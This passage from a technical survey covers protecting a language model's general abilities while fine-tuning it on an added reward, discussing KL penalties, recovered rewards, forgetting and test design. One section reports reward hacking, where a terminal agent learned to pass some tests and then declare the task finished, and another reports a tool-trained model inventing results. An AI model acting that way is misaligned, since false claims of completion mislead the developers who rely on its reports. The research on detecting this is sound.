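Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a style reward from one task could help train a new policy on another. The tasks were walking or running to a goal and following steering commands. With a discriminator trained alongside the policy, AMP produced very natural movement on the goal task, at a distance of 1.91 from the recordings. When the researchers froze the final discriminator from the steering task and reused it on the goal task, the distance rose to 316, worse than the 233 with no style reward. FMP's frozen model worked on both tasks, with distances of 5.42 and 4.04.

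A likely explanation is that the final discriminator had been learning to distinguish recordings from the motion of a policy that already moved well, so it gave poor guidance to a new policy that moved badly. McKinney and colleagues saw something similar when they trained new policies on frozen rewards. The same problem could arise when a critic is trained on one policy's text and then reused with an auxiliary reward. A reward from a frozen SFT model is closer to FMP's, since its training data doesn't depend on the new policy's mistakes.

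In a further experiment, the researchers applied the style reward to only part of the robot's body. When it covered only the legs, their distance from the recordings was 9.0, but the upper body's was 735, compared with 16.7 under the full reward. The robot reached its goal in every version, so measuring task success alone would not have revealed the problem. A language model's general performance could be lost in the same way if neither reward covered it.

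#### Other ways to combine the rewards

Cheng and colleagues didn't simply add the rewards. For walking, leaving out a term for smooth actions, they used

total reward = task reward × (β + (1 − β) × style reward)

Here β is the minimum share of the task reward that the robot keeps, however badly it moves. If β is 0.2, an action with a task reward of 1 and a style reward of 0.5 earns 0.6. Without this minimum, a robot that still moves very badly early in training would earn almost nothing for progress on the task.

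For tennis and box carrying, they estimated separately how much each action improved each reward, put the estimates on a common scale, and then took a weighted sum. A recovered reward has no natural scale, but with this method, multiplying one reward by ten doesn't change its influence.

### Adding a requirement to a finished policy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on three simulated robots that had already learned to move forward. HalfCheetah has two legs, Hopper has one and Ant has four. The auxiliary reward penalized HalfCheetah for bending a hind-leg joint, as if the joint's motor were faulty, and rewarded Hopper for height and Ant for moving sideways.

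The starting policies came from reinforcement learning on a known reward. The customization methods didn't use that reward, but the researchers used it afterwards to measure how much of the original skill remained. One method trained on the auxiliary reward alone. A second added a KL penalty, and a third, residual policy gradient, gave the original policy's log-probability and the entropy bonus separate weights. For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy directly on the true sum of both rewards.

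| Robot | Method | Original reward | Auxiliary reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Starting policy | 5,897 | −540 | 5,357 |
| | Auxiliary reward only | −1,150 | −164 | −1,314 |
| | KL penalty | 5,776 | −358 | 5,419 |
| | Separate weights | 5,845 | −356 | 5,488 |
| | True sum | 6,011 | −455 | 5,556 |
| Hopper | Starting policy | 3,689 | 1,444 | 5,134 |
| | Auxiliary reward only | 2,224 | 1,490 | 3,715 |
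| | KL penalty | 2,400 | 1,464 | 3,864 |
| | Separate weights | 2,952 | 1,450 | 4,401 |
| | True sum | 3,669 | 1,474 | 5,143 |
| Ant | Starting policy | 4,581 | 294 | 4,875 |
| | Auxiliary reward only | 726 | 3,614 | 4,341 |
| | KL penalty | 369 | 3,651 | 4,019 |
| | Separate weights | 1,341 | 4,227 | 5,568 |
| | True sum | 3,543 | 2,642 | 6,185 |

The clearest success was on HalfCheetah. Training on the auxiliary reward alone left the agent unable to run, while using separate weights reduced the leg penalty by a third and lowered the original reward by less than 1 percent. The KL penalty did almost as well.

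In Ant, separate weights raised the combined reward by 693 points, but the original reward fell by 71 percent. Some loss was unavoidable because Ant can't put all its effort into both directions. But the policy trained on the true sum lost only 23 percent of the original reward and still had a higher combined reward. A developer who wants to preserve existing behaviour therefore has to measure it separately, even when the combined reward is improving.

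In Hopper, every customization method lowered the total reward. Even training on the true sum added only 9 points, so there was little to gain. With separate weights, the auxiliary reward rose by 5 points and the original fell by 738. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the starting policy, which was not truly soft-optimal, as their theory assumes it to be.

The comparison is limited evidence about KL penalties because the KL weight was so small. The researchers set it equal to the entropy weight from the original training, which was only 0.0001 for Ant. At that weight, taking an action that was 22,000 times less likely under the starting policy would reduce the reward by just 0.001 points, while moving sideways at one metre per second added 1 point per step, so the penalty could do little to preserve the original skill. With separate weights, the log-probability had a weight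 of 0.01, a hundred times larger. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 might have preserved more of the skill, but the researchers did not report that setting.

If the entropy weight stayed at 0.0001, the optimal policy would also raise the original probabilities to the power of 100. This would remove nearly all variety from a chat assistant's responses, though it may be acceptable for a robot that needs only one good way to walk.

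Small errors in the training formula can matter as much as the weights. Before adding any auxiliary reward, Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared ways of including the entropy bonus. On the HalfCheetah robot, their version averaged 4,994 points, while a version that counted the current step's entropy twice averaged −115 with the same entropy weight. The gap was much smaller for the other two robots.

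### Starting from an imitator

*Residual-MPPI* includes an experiment closer to the original proposal, in which the starting policy was learned from demonstrations. The researchers recorded a trained HalfCheetah and taught a second policy to imitate it. They then used residual Q-learning to add a penalty for bending the hind leg, and this penalty was ten times as strong as the one in the previous experiment.

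After 4 million steps, the penalty had fallen from 3,260 to 271 points, and the original reward was slightly higher, at 2,382 compared with 2,289. So an imitator's log-probability can preserve a skill while a hand-written reward changes how the robot performs it. But this took a lot of training, and after 200,000 steps the new policy earned only 704 points of the original reward.

The result was very different for a simulated swimmer in the same study, whose auxiliary reward penalized bending a joint it needed for swimming. Residual Q-learning raised the total reward from −245 to −11, but the original reward fell from 346 to −2, which means the swimmer had practically stopped moving forward. Training on the true sum had the same effect. The algorithm had optimized the combined reward as intended, but the penalty was so strong that staying still scored higher than swimming.

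*Residual-MPPI* uses a planner to adjust an existing policy's actions without training a new policy. Before each action, the planner generates many variations on what the existing policy would do next and predicts where each would lead. It scores each variation by the auxiliary reward plus a weighted log-probability under the existing policy, then combines the best variations into a plan and carries out the first step.

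The researchers used this planner to keep GT Sophy, the champion-level racing agent, from cutting across the grass. The table gives averages over 30 laps. The fine-tuned planner used about 100 more laps to improve its predictions.

| Method | Lap time | Time steps spent off the track |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy | 117.8 s | 93.1 |
| Planner | 123.3 s | 9.0 |
| Planner, fine-tuned | 122.9 s | 4.4 |
| Residual Q-learning, 80,000 laps | 130.0 s | 0.9 |

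When the researchers removed the log-probability and planned for the auxiliary reward alone, the car couldn't complete a lap. They point out that the car could earn a reward for staying on the track without moving. The log-probability rewarded it for continuing to race.

On simpler tasks, the log-probability term often made little difference. HalfCheetah's total was 1,936 with it and 1,940 without it. The term had a weight of only one ten-millionth, and the planner was already choosing among slight variations on the original policy's actions. Staying close to those actions can therefore protect a skill even when the recovered reward contributes almost nothing. On Ant, where the two goals conflicted, the term raised the total from 6,104 to 6,847.

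### Q-Adapter

In *Q-Adapter*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied residual Q-learning to language models. They assume the existing model is optimal for some unknown reward and try to maximize a weighted sum of that reward and a new one, plus an entropy bonus. The new reward represents people's preferences between answers, so it isn't designed by hand.

The original model stays frozen, and an attached adapter, a relatively small set of trainable weights, learns the residual value Q_R. The customized model combines Q_R with the original model's log-probability, weighted by ω′, as in residual Q-learning. The original model therefore still influences every token the customized model writes, and a larger ω′ increases that influence.

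#### Learning the adapter from preferences

Residual Q-learning normally starts with a known auxiliary reward and computes Q_R. Li, Zhang and colleagues reverse this, using the same update equation to find the auxiliary reward that a given Q_R implies. Their version of the equation discounts later tokens.

Each training example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The training program adds up the implied rewards of the tokens in each answer. If the preferred answer's total is higher by d, the model predicts that a person would choose it with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), so a difference of 1 gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the adapter to make the recorded choices more likely, with a penalty that keeps the implied rewards from growing too large.

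Li, Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement on a KL penalty, because their objective contains the model's original reward and not just its log-probability. But those two differ only by scale and shaping if the model is soft-optimal. Without the discount, and writing p for the customized model and α̂ for the entropy weight, the total implied reward of an answer works out as

α̂ log p(y|x) − ω′ log π(y|x) + a term that depends only on the prompt

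The last term cancels when the program compares two answers to the same prompt. If ω′ and α̂ are equal, the remaining terms are the reward used in direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from preference pairs and has an implicit KL penalty. Wang, Zhu and colleagues proposed a version of DPO with unequal weights that matches the general formula. DPO already includes the original reward in the same sense as Q-Adapter, so any advantage of Q-Adapter over ordinary DPO would have to come from the choice of weights, the discount, the penalty on large rewards or the adapter's design.

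#### What Llama kept

The main experiment customized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, with the Domain-Specific Preference (DSP) dataset. This contains answers in styles suited to academic, business, entertainment and literary settings. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each domain and compared Q-Adapter with four other methods:

- SFT on the preferred answers.
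- Replay, which mixes those answers with the original model's own answers to the same prompts and then applies SFT.
- DPO.
- PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty.

All the methods trained the same kind of adapter. The researchers measured general performance with tests of knowledge (MMLU and MMLU-Pro), grade-school maths (GSM8K), multi-step reasoning (BBH) and instruction following (IFEval). The table averages the percentage scores over the four domains. PPO has a second row because its model for the business domain failed badly.

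| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | BBH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 67.7 | 37.4 | 84.5 | 48.9 | 79.2 |
| Q-Adapter | 66.6 | 36.0 | 77.9 | 46.4 | 69.1 |
| SFT | 63.5 | 31.8 | 72.9 | 44.0 | 62.4 |
| Replay | 64.8 | 34.5 | 76.3 | 45.7 | 65.3 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 29.7 | 73.9 | 45.7 | 63.6 |
| PPO | 62.1 | 29.0 | 62.0 | 41.5 | 52.0 |
| PPO without business | 64.4 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 45.3 | 65.9 |

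Q-Adapter had the best score in 19 of the 20 combinations of domain and test, though some margins were tiny. In the academic domain, for example, it beat PPO on BBH by 47.34 to 47.23. During training in that domain, the MMLU scores of DPO and Replay dropped noticeably, while Q-Adapter's stayed fairly stable.

Even so, Q-Adapter lost 10 points on instruction following and nearly 7 on maths. Those losses were about 40 percent smaller than SFT's, and its loss on MMLU was about three-quarters smaller. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have concluded that customization barely reduced the model's existing abilities.

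The business-domain model trained with PPO scored 23.1 percent on GSM8K and 10.5 percent on IFEval. A KL penalty doesn't prevent a collapse if its weight is too small or training is unstable, and we can't tell from the scores which of these happened.

GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the SFT model's to measure the new preference. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, corrected for GPT-4o's tendency to favour longer answers.

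| Domain | Q-Adapter | Replay | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 55.6 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 53.4 |
| Business | 53.8 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 42.5 |
| Entertainment | 63.8 | 46.7 | 46.3 | 56.7 |
| Literature | 58.2 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 51.5 |

Q-Adapter won in every domain, so it apparently didn't retain more of Llama's general abilities just by learning less of the new preference. But the win rates don't measure only how well each model learned that preference. SFT had damaged the comparison model's general abilities, so GPT-4o may have chosen Q-Adapter's answers partly because they kept more of Llama's original quality. A win rate for the original Llama would have helped separate these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

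#### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the original objective was clearer. They first trained Llama with DPO on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. They then customized the resulting model on the harmlessness part and tested it on both. Q-Adapter performed well on each, Replay was comparable and DPO did worse. They left out PPO because they had trouble keeping its training stable.

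Between 0.001 and 0.03, larger values of ω′ generally favoured helpfulness and smaller ones favoured harmlessness, as the theory predicts. At 0.1, training could become unstable, so a developer who wants more protection for the old behaviour can't simply keep raising ω′.

### How close this comes to the calculator problem

Training Q-Adapter requires preference pairs, which a developer could produce from a hand-written reward. For example, a program could generate two answers to the pens question and label the one that scores higher under *ARCHER*'s calculator formula as preferred. The adapter would then learn whatever that formula rewards, including its mistakes about partial credit.

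The original reward also differs from the proposal. The Llama model's training had gone beyond SFT, and Li, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that it included reinforcement learning from human feedback. They leave models trained only with SFT to future work. The formulas still apply to such models, but these experiments don't show how much general performance those models would keep.

Damani and colleagues' program-repair work combines a reward learned from human demonstrations with an automatic check, so it is closer in both respects. But its results measure how well a model performs the task it is trained on, whereas Q-Adapter's benchmarks measure abilities outside the training task.

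A direct test of the calculator proposal would train three copies of one SFT model with the same calculator reward: one with no protection, one with a well-tuned KL penalty and one with an explicit recovered reward. It would then compare the copies' arithmetic, to see whether they had learned the skill, and their condolence letters, to see how much the training had worsened their writing.

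## Why can behaviour on unrelated queries get worse?

Adding a calculator reward can make the model's condolence letters worse in real training, though in theory it needn't change them. Training adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, and it often samples no letters. The auxiliary reward may also score letters when it shouldn't, and habits the model picks up on calculator questions can spread to the letters. A recovered reward can counteract each of these problems, but it acts directly only on the prompts that training samples.

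### One set of weights for every prompt

Because a language model computes every answer from the same weights, reinforcing a response y to one prompt changes the log-probability of a response y′ to another prompt by roughly

η × A × (g · g′)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and A is the amount by which y's reward exceeded the average. The gradient g lists how strongly the log-probability of y depends on each weight, and g′ does the same for y′. Their dot product, g · g′, is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. When the two responses depend on the same weights in the same way, raising the probability of y also raises that of y′, but the effect is small if they depend on different weights.

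Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model learns to call the calculator by changing a single weight, and that this change raises the odds of a call by the same factor on every prompt. To raise the chance of a call on the pens question from 5 percent to 95 percent, the odds must rise from 1/19 to 19, a factor of 361.

| Prompt | Chance of a call before | Chance of a call after |
|---|---|---|
| 347 boxes of 28 pens | 5% | 95% |
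| 2 + 2 | 1% | 78% |
| Condolence letter | 0.0001% | 0.04% |

Calls are still rare for the letter because they were so rare there to begin with, but the model now makes a call most of the time for the sum that needs no calculator. A real model has billions of weights and can learn to treat the two sums differently if training rewards it for doing so. If "2 + 2" is among the training prompts, *ARCHER*'s formula deducts 0.2 for a needless call, and the recovered reward favours a direct answer because the demonstrations contain one. If the training prompts include no such sums, neither reward discourages needless calls on them.

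### Prompts that training leaves out

A KL penalty has the same limit, because the training program computes it only on responses to training prompts. OpenAI ran into this with InstructGPT, an early assistant based on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and then ran reinforcement learning on customers' prompts with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. People preferred the resulting answers, but scores fell on several public language tests, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax.

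Their remedy was to keep training on some of the original pretraining text. With p as the new policy and π as the SFT model, they maximized

average of [reward − β log(p/π)] on customer prompts + γ × average of log p on pretraining text

The weight γ controls how much the pretraining text counts during fine-tuning. Including this text reduced the drop in performance on every test and left people's preferences largely unchanged. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but still scored lower on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2.

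Increasing the KL penalty cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the two reading scores. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference policy gave similar results, so the choice of reference doesn't explain the failure. The penalty more likely failed because customers' prompts lack many kinds of writing found in pretraining text.

A more recent method replays the model's own answers instead. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the current model answers a few prompts from earlier tasks, a task reward filters out the bad answers, and SFT continues on the remaining answers and the new data. In the hardest case, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average performance loss on earlier tasks fell from 13.93 points to 2.29 with a 1 percent replay budget and to 0.65 with 10 percent. The method needs old prompts and a way to check the answers,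 but developers have no automatic check for some tasks, such as writing condolence letters.

#### Random text as protection

Average scores can hide large losses on individual benchmarks. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read both images and text, on one task at a time. After reinforcement learning on medical image questions, the smallest model answered 99.8 percent of them correctly, but its score on one of ten unrelated benchmarks had fallen by 67 percent. The benchmarks with the largest losses tested skills such as counting objects in pictures. Average scores across the ten stayed flat because science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs.

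A KL penalty on the training prompts did not reliably prevent worse behaviour on unrelated queries. Even with the penalty, performance fell by as much as 36 percent among the Qwen models, and a Gemma 4 model fell by 52.7 percent on one benchmark. The penalty weights in the main experiments were at most 0.01, so a stronger penalty might have prevented more of the decline, but the model would probably have learned less.

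Kumar, Zhang and colleagues then applied a penalty on text other than the training prompts. They recorded the starting model's next-token predictions on 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens and penalized changes to those predictions during training. Across three tasks and three model sizes, no benchmark score fell by more than 9.1 percent. Every established method they ran on all of these tasks and sizes lowered at least one benchmark score by 36 percent or more.

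Random text works because it exercises weights that many skills share, even though nobody would send it as a prompt. Real examples were more efficient in small numbers, but they mainly protected the skills they covered. On six further benchmarks, the worst loss was 29.9 percent with real examples and 7.4 percent with random tokens. Random text can prevent incidental drift, but the researchers prove that protecting abilities close to the new task requires relevant examples. For the chat assistant, random text might protect the letters, but "2 + 2" would still have to appear in training.

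These figures probably overstate the danger to a chat assistant, because four text-only models forgot far less than the vision models did.

#### When sampling isn't enough

Adding requests for letters to the training prompts does nothing by itself if the auxiliary reward is the only reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every letter scores 1, none is above average, so the letters contribute nothing to the update.

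A recovered reward fixes this when training also includes the entropy bonus. With both in place, letters that the new model writes more often than the SFT model did score below average, so training pushes their probability back down. An ordinary KL penalty towards the SFT model has the same effect.

How well a KL penalty preserves existing behaviour also depends on which responses it covers. In *BAPO*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the chat model Phi-3-mini on various preferences with DPO, whose implicit KL penalty covers only the preferred and rejected answers in the data. The model's own original answers to the same prompts became less likely, although the data did not mark them as rejected. Training for a friendly style noticeably reduced honesty scores, while training for academic answers raised them.

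Lee and colleagues added a penalty that applies whenever an original answer becomes less likely than it was at the start of training, which kept scores on knowledge tests roughly steady. This problem should be smaller with reinforcement learning, because it trains on samples from the model, and these still include the original answers, at least early in training.

### A reward that applies to the wrong prompts

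*ARCHER*'s tool reward works only because each maths problem comes with a reference solution that shows whether the problem needs a calculator. Ordinary chat prompts have no such label. If a developer gives a reward of 1 for any valid tool call, the reward also applies when a user asks for a condolence letter, and it changes the optimal policy for that request.

The recovered reward discourages unneeded calls, but it discourages useful calls just as strongly. Suppose calls are equally rare at first in letters and in answers to calculator questions, and earn the same reward in both. If the optimal policy then makes a call in half of its answers to calculator questions, it will also make one in half of its letters. The demonstrations contained neither kind of call, so they provide no basis for a recovered reward that allows one and forbids the other.

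The auxiliary reward has to supply the distinction between types of query. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) tested hand-designed rewards that made this distinction. The model trained without it did worse on a separate collection of language tasks.

### Habits that carry over

A model can also learn general habits that raise its reward during fine-tuning. One is reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the reward to score well without doing what the developer wanted. The model may keep doing this on tasks where it doesn't increase the reward.

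Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, saw this in models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. In an early experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B partial credit:

reward = 0.5 × share of tests passed + 0.5 if all tests passed

A model that passes eight tests out of ten and stops gets a reward of 0.4, which is much less than 1 but more than it would get if it tried to pass them all and broke what already worked. During reinforcement learning, rewards and scores on tasks like the training tasks rose, but scores on other terminal benchmarks fell below where they had started. Responses also got shorter. From this and the command histories, the researchers concluded that the model had learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished.

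The model in that run had first gone through SFT on about 13,600 demonstrations covering a narrow range of skills. When Yao and colleagues started instead from a model trained on 78,000 demonstrations that were more varied, and kept everything else the same, reinforcement learning improved scores on the other benchmarks, even with partial credit. They suggest that a model that can do the whole task relies less on shortcuts. The second set was also nearly six times larger, so the improvement may not be due to variety alone. Faulty tests in the training environments, which they had not yet filtered, may have added to the original problem.

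A recovered reward could in principle correct a model's tendency to stop before completing a task, since good demonstrations complete theirs. But Li, Vu and colleagues found that a log-probability reward without an entropy bonus favours short responses, so it would make this tendency worse.

All the benchmarks in this study involved terminal work, so the results show that a shortcut can spread to neighbouring tasks, but not whether it would affect something like letter writing. In other cases, the affected tasks differed more from the training tasks. After Yin, Sha and colleagues trained a model to use tools, it invented results more often when it had no suitable tool. After medical training, the worst-affected models in Kumar, Zhang and colleagues' study still wrote fluent, well-organized reasoning, but it no longer matched the picture. They described objects that weren't there, jumped to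 an answer or stopped checking their work. The models may have carried these habits over from the medical questions, or training may have damaged their ability to read images.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less than SFT?

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning catastrophic forgetting. Two groups reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes much less of it than SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues trained each model on one of three tasks, which were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic game (Countdown). The SFT demonstrations came from a 70-billion-parameter model. Each table cell gives the gain on the training task, then the average loss on the other tests, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

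| Model | Training task | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2; 27.8 | 18.4; 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1; 38.5 | 14.6; −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5; 36.4 | 60.4; −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2; 5.6 | 17.0; 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4; 14.6 | 8.4; 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4; 29.2 | 29.2; −0.3 |

The KL penalty seems to explain little of why RL causes less forgetting than SFT. When Chen and colleagues removed it, gains and losses stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. They attribute RL's advantage to on-policy data, meaning responses written by the model being trained. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but collecting new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it.

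If reinforcement learning on a single narrow task barely lowers a text model's average performance on unrelated queries, there is less reason to add a recovered reward purely as protection. But the figures are averages over a few tests, and the vision models had severe losses that their averages did not show.

#### KL divergence as a warning sign

One explanation, from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), is that many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. The paper proves that, for a pass-or-fail reward and under simplifying conditions, training converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

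In the pens example, the SFT model makes the call 5 percent of the time, and 90 percent of those answers are courteous. Training it on a pass-or-fail reward for the call produces a model that always makes the call and is still courteous 90 percent of the time. Its divergence from the SFT model is −log 0.05, or 3.0. SFT on demonstrations that always make the call but are courteous only half the time produces a divergence of 3.5. The extra 0.5 is unnecessary movement, which here comes from the loss of courtesy.

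To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about recognizing clothes. Divergence from the starting model, measured only on the digits, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58 percent. When they used SFT with the correct labels that required the least divergence, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In language models trained on maths, science and tool use, divergence on the new task explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

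If this relationship is causal, a recovered reward or KL penalty on calculator questions would protect letters even if training never sampled one. The evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship didn't always hold in their experiments, and the large losses among vision models trained with a KL penalty suggest that the penalty doesn't guarantee protection. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a larger divergence on one task would damage another.

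#### The learning rate

Later work suggests that SFT can harm other abilities less than the 2025 comparisons showed. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated several of those comparisons with smaller learning rates and smaller batches. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, these settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, a difference of one question out of 97, but retained 9.27 points more on a set of earlier abilities. They also reran the MMLU case in which Llama had lost 38.5 points. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

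*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) supports this. It varied which model wrote the training data and kept the rest of the process fixed. The learning rate determined how much the model forgot, while on-policy data helped it generalize to harder versions of the task.

On-policy training still had an advantage on questions from the American bar exam, the hardest case Joshi and colleagues tried. They compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model is given the demonstration and uses it to guide the model's own answers token by token. When they allowed an average loss of at most 3 points on earlier abilities, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the exam and SFT gained 7.3.

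A developer can't tell from the new task alone whether a learning rate is too high. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and how far the weights moved, but couldn't use either to distinguish the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others, so they had to test the earlier abilities directly.

#### Forgetting during a single run

A model can also lose abilities it has just learned through reinforcement learning. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that the useful part of the data keeps changing even when the set of prompts is fixed. Once a model solves a prompt every time, GRPO gets no signal from that prompt and stops reinforcing the solution, so later updates can erode the model's ability to solve it.

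They measure this by tracking each prompt's best success rate so far:

net improvement = gain from start to best − loss from best to now

To isolate the effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful responses from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For one Llama model on programming tasks, the original order gave a gain of 41.8 points and a loss of 12.4, while shuffling gave a gain of 37.5 and a loss of 4.3. The shuffled version therefore finished 3.8 points ahead despite a smaller peak gain. Live training can't use this kind of shuffling because the later responses don't exist yet, but they found that replaying earlier successes reduced forgetting there too.

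### Testing whether general performance survived

The recovered reward is a poor measure of general performance after training, because the model was trained to increase it. A developer needs separate tests, including some they did not use to choose the settings.

The type of test matters as well as the subject. Joshi and colleagues saw most of the losses in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, maths solutions or a refusal of a harmful request. Scores on multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, stayed comparatively stable, as they did with Q-Adapter.

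The nine categories included two safety checks, one for refusing harmful requests and one for resisting attempts to trick the model into complying. Tests of any new skill should include such checks, even when the skill is as harmless as arithmetic, because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. Standard benchmarks don't detect changes in tone, but people can compare letters from the old and new models without knowing which model wrote which. A program can count calculator calls on prompts that don't need them.

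#### How small a loss can a test detect?

At 80 percent accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 points. If two models are tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so a true loss of one point would usually go unnoticed.

Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one is more precise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. In *When to Adapt*, for example, Hou and Wang (2026) trained an add-on module for sorting news articles and tested the model on medical questions. Accuracy fell only from 53.65 to 53.60 percent, but 3.80 percent of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.75 percent from wrong to right.

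With that many changed answers, the standard error of a paired comparison on 1,000 questions is √(0.0755/1,000), or about 0.9 points. A developer would need about 6,000 paired questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point loss at the usual 5 percent significance level, compared with about 25,000 questions per model if each model answered a different set. Reading the changed answers is also useful, because the score can stay the same even when the model fails a group of questions it used to get right. If the models sample their answers at random, running the old model twice shows how many answers change by chance.

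#### Setting a limit in advance

"No significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small. It is better to decide before training how much loss is acceptable, then require evidence that the true loss is smaller. Joshi and colleagues set limits of 2 and 3 points on the average loss when choosing their settings, but they compared the measured loss with these limits without allowing for error.

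Suppose the largest allowed loss is 2 points and the new model scores 0.5 points lower on 1,000 paired questions. With a standard error of 0.87, the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the loss is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.87, or 1.9 points, so the model passes. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the same measured loss would give an upper end of 3.4 points, and the new model would fail.

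A limit on the average can still allow one ability to collapse. If the score on one of ten benchmarks falls by 67 percent, rises of about 7.5 percent on the other nine cancel it out in the average. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues therefore report the average change over the worst benchmark, the worst two, and so on up to all ten.

Looking at the worst result creates a bias, because some score will be low by chance. If training had no effect and each of ten benchmarks had a standard error of 0.87 points, the worst would still show a drop of about 1.3 points on average. A developer who finds a drop of that size should retest the same ability with new questions before deciding that training caused it.

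## When does improving one reward lower another?

A reward can fall even on the prompts where training measures it, because the model is learning from a combination of rewards. Combining several rewards into one score is called scalarization, and its simplest form is a weighted sum. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study cross-objective interference, in which training on a combined score improves some objectives while others get worse. They derive a rule for whether each reward rises or falls.

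### One small step of training

Let p(y) be the probability that the current model gives response y to a prompt, and let s(y) be the combined score. A small training step replaces p with the distribution q that maximizes

average of s under q − (1/η) KL(q ‖ p)

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. This is KL-penalized fine-tuning with the current model in place of the frozen SFT model, so the solution has the same form as before:

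q(y) = p(y) exp(η s(y)) / Z

When η is small, exp(η s(y)) is close to 1 + η s(y), and Z is close to 1 + η s̄, where s̄ is the current average score. Dividing one by the other gives

q(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η (s(y) − s̄)]

Responses that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. To find the effect on any single reward r, multiply both sides by r(y) and add up over all responses:

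change in average r ≈ η [average of r × s − (average of r) × (average of s)] = η Cov(r, s)

To first order in η, a reward r rises if its covariance with the combined score s is positive and falls if it is negative. The covariance is positive when responses with above-average r also tend to have above-average s. With many prompts, it is computed among responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. The combined score can't fall to first order, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative.

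Algorithms such as GRPO also clip their updates, ignoring part of the signal once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio. Lu and Jiang prove that the rule still holds with clipping if the ignored part is small enough.

### Where the recovered reward starts to fall

Let R be the recovered reward, A the auxiliary reward and w the auxiliary weight. The covariance of R with the combined score is

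Cov(R, R + wA) = Var(R) + w Cov(R, A)

Suppose R and A each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.5, so responses with calculator calls tend to resemble the demonstrations less. The covariance of R with the combined reward R + wA is then 1 − 0.5w, so the recovered reward starts to fall once w passes 2. The covariance of A with the combined reward is w − 0.5, so the auxiliary reward falls when w is below 0.5.

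| Auxiliary weight | Covariance of recovered reward with sum | Covariance of auxiliary reward with sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.875 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Both rewards rise at any weight between 0.5 and 2. A stronger conflict narrows this range, and at a correlation of −1 no weight raises both. The range also depends on the scale of the recovered reward, R, which demonstrations don't determine. Multiplying R by ten moves the upper limit from 2 to 20.

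A developer can estimate these quantities before training by sampling several responses to each prompt and scoring them with both rewards. But if no sample contains a calculator call, the auxiliary reward may be the same for all of them. The estimated covariance between the two rewards is then zero, and the developer can't use it to predict what will happen when calls appear.

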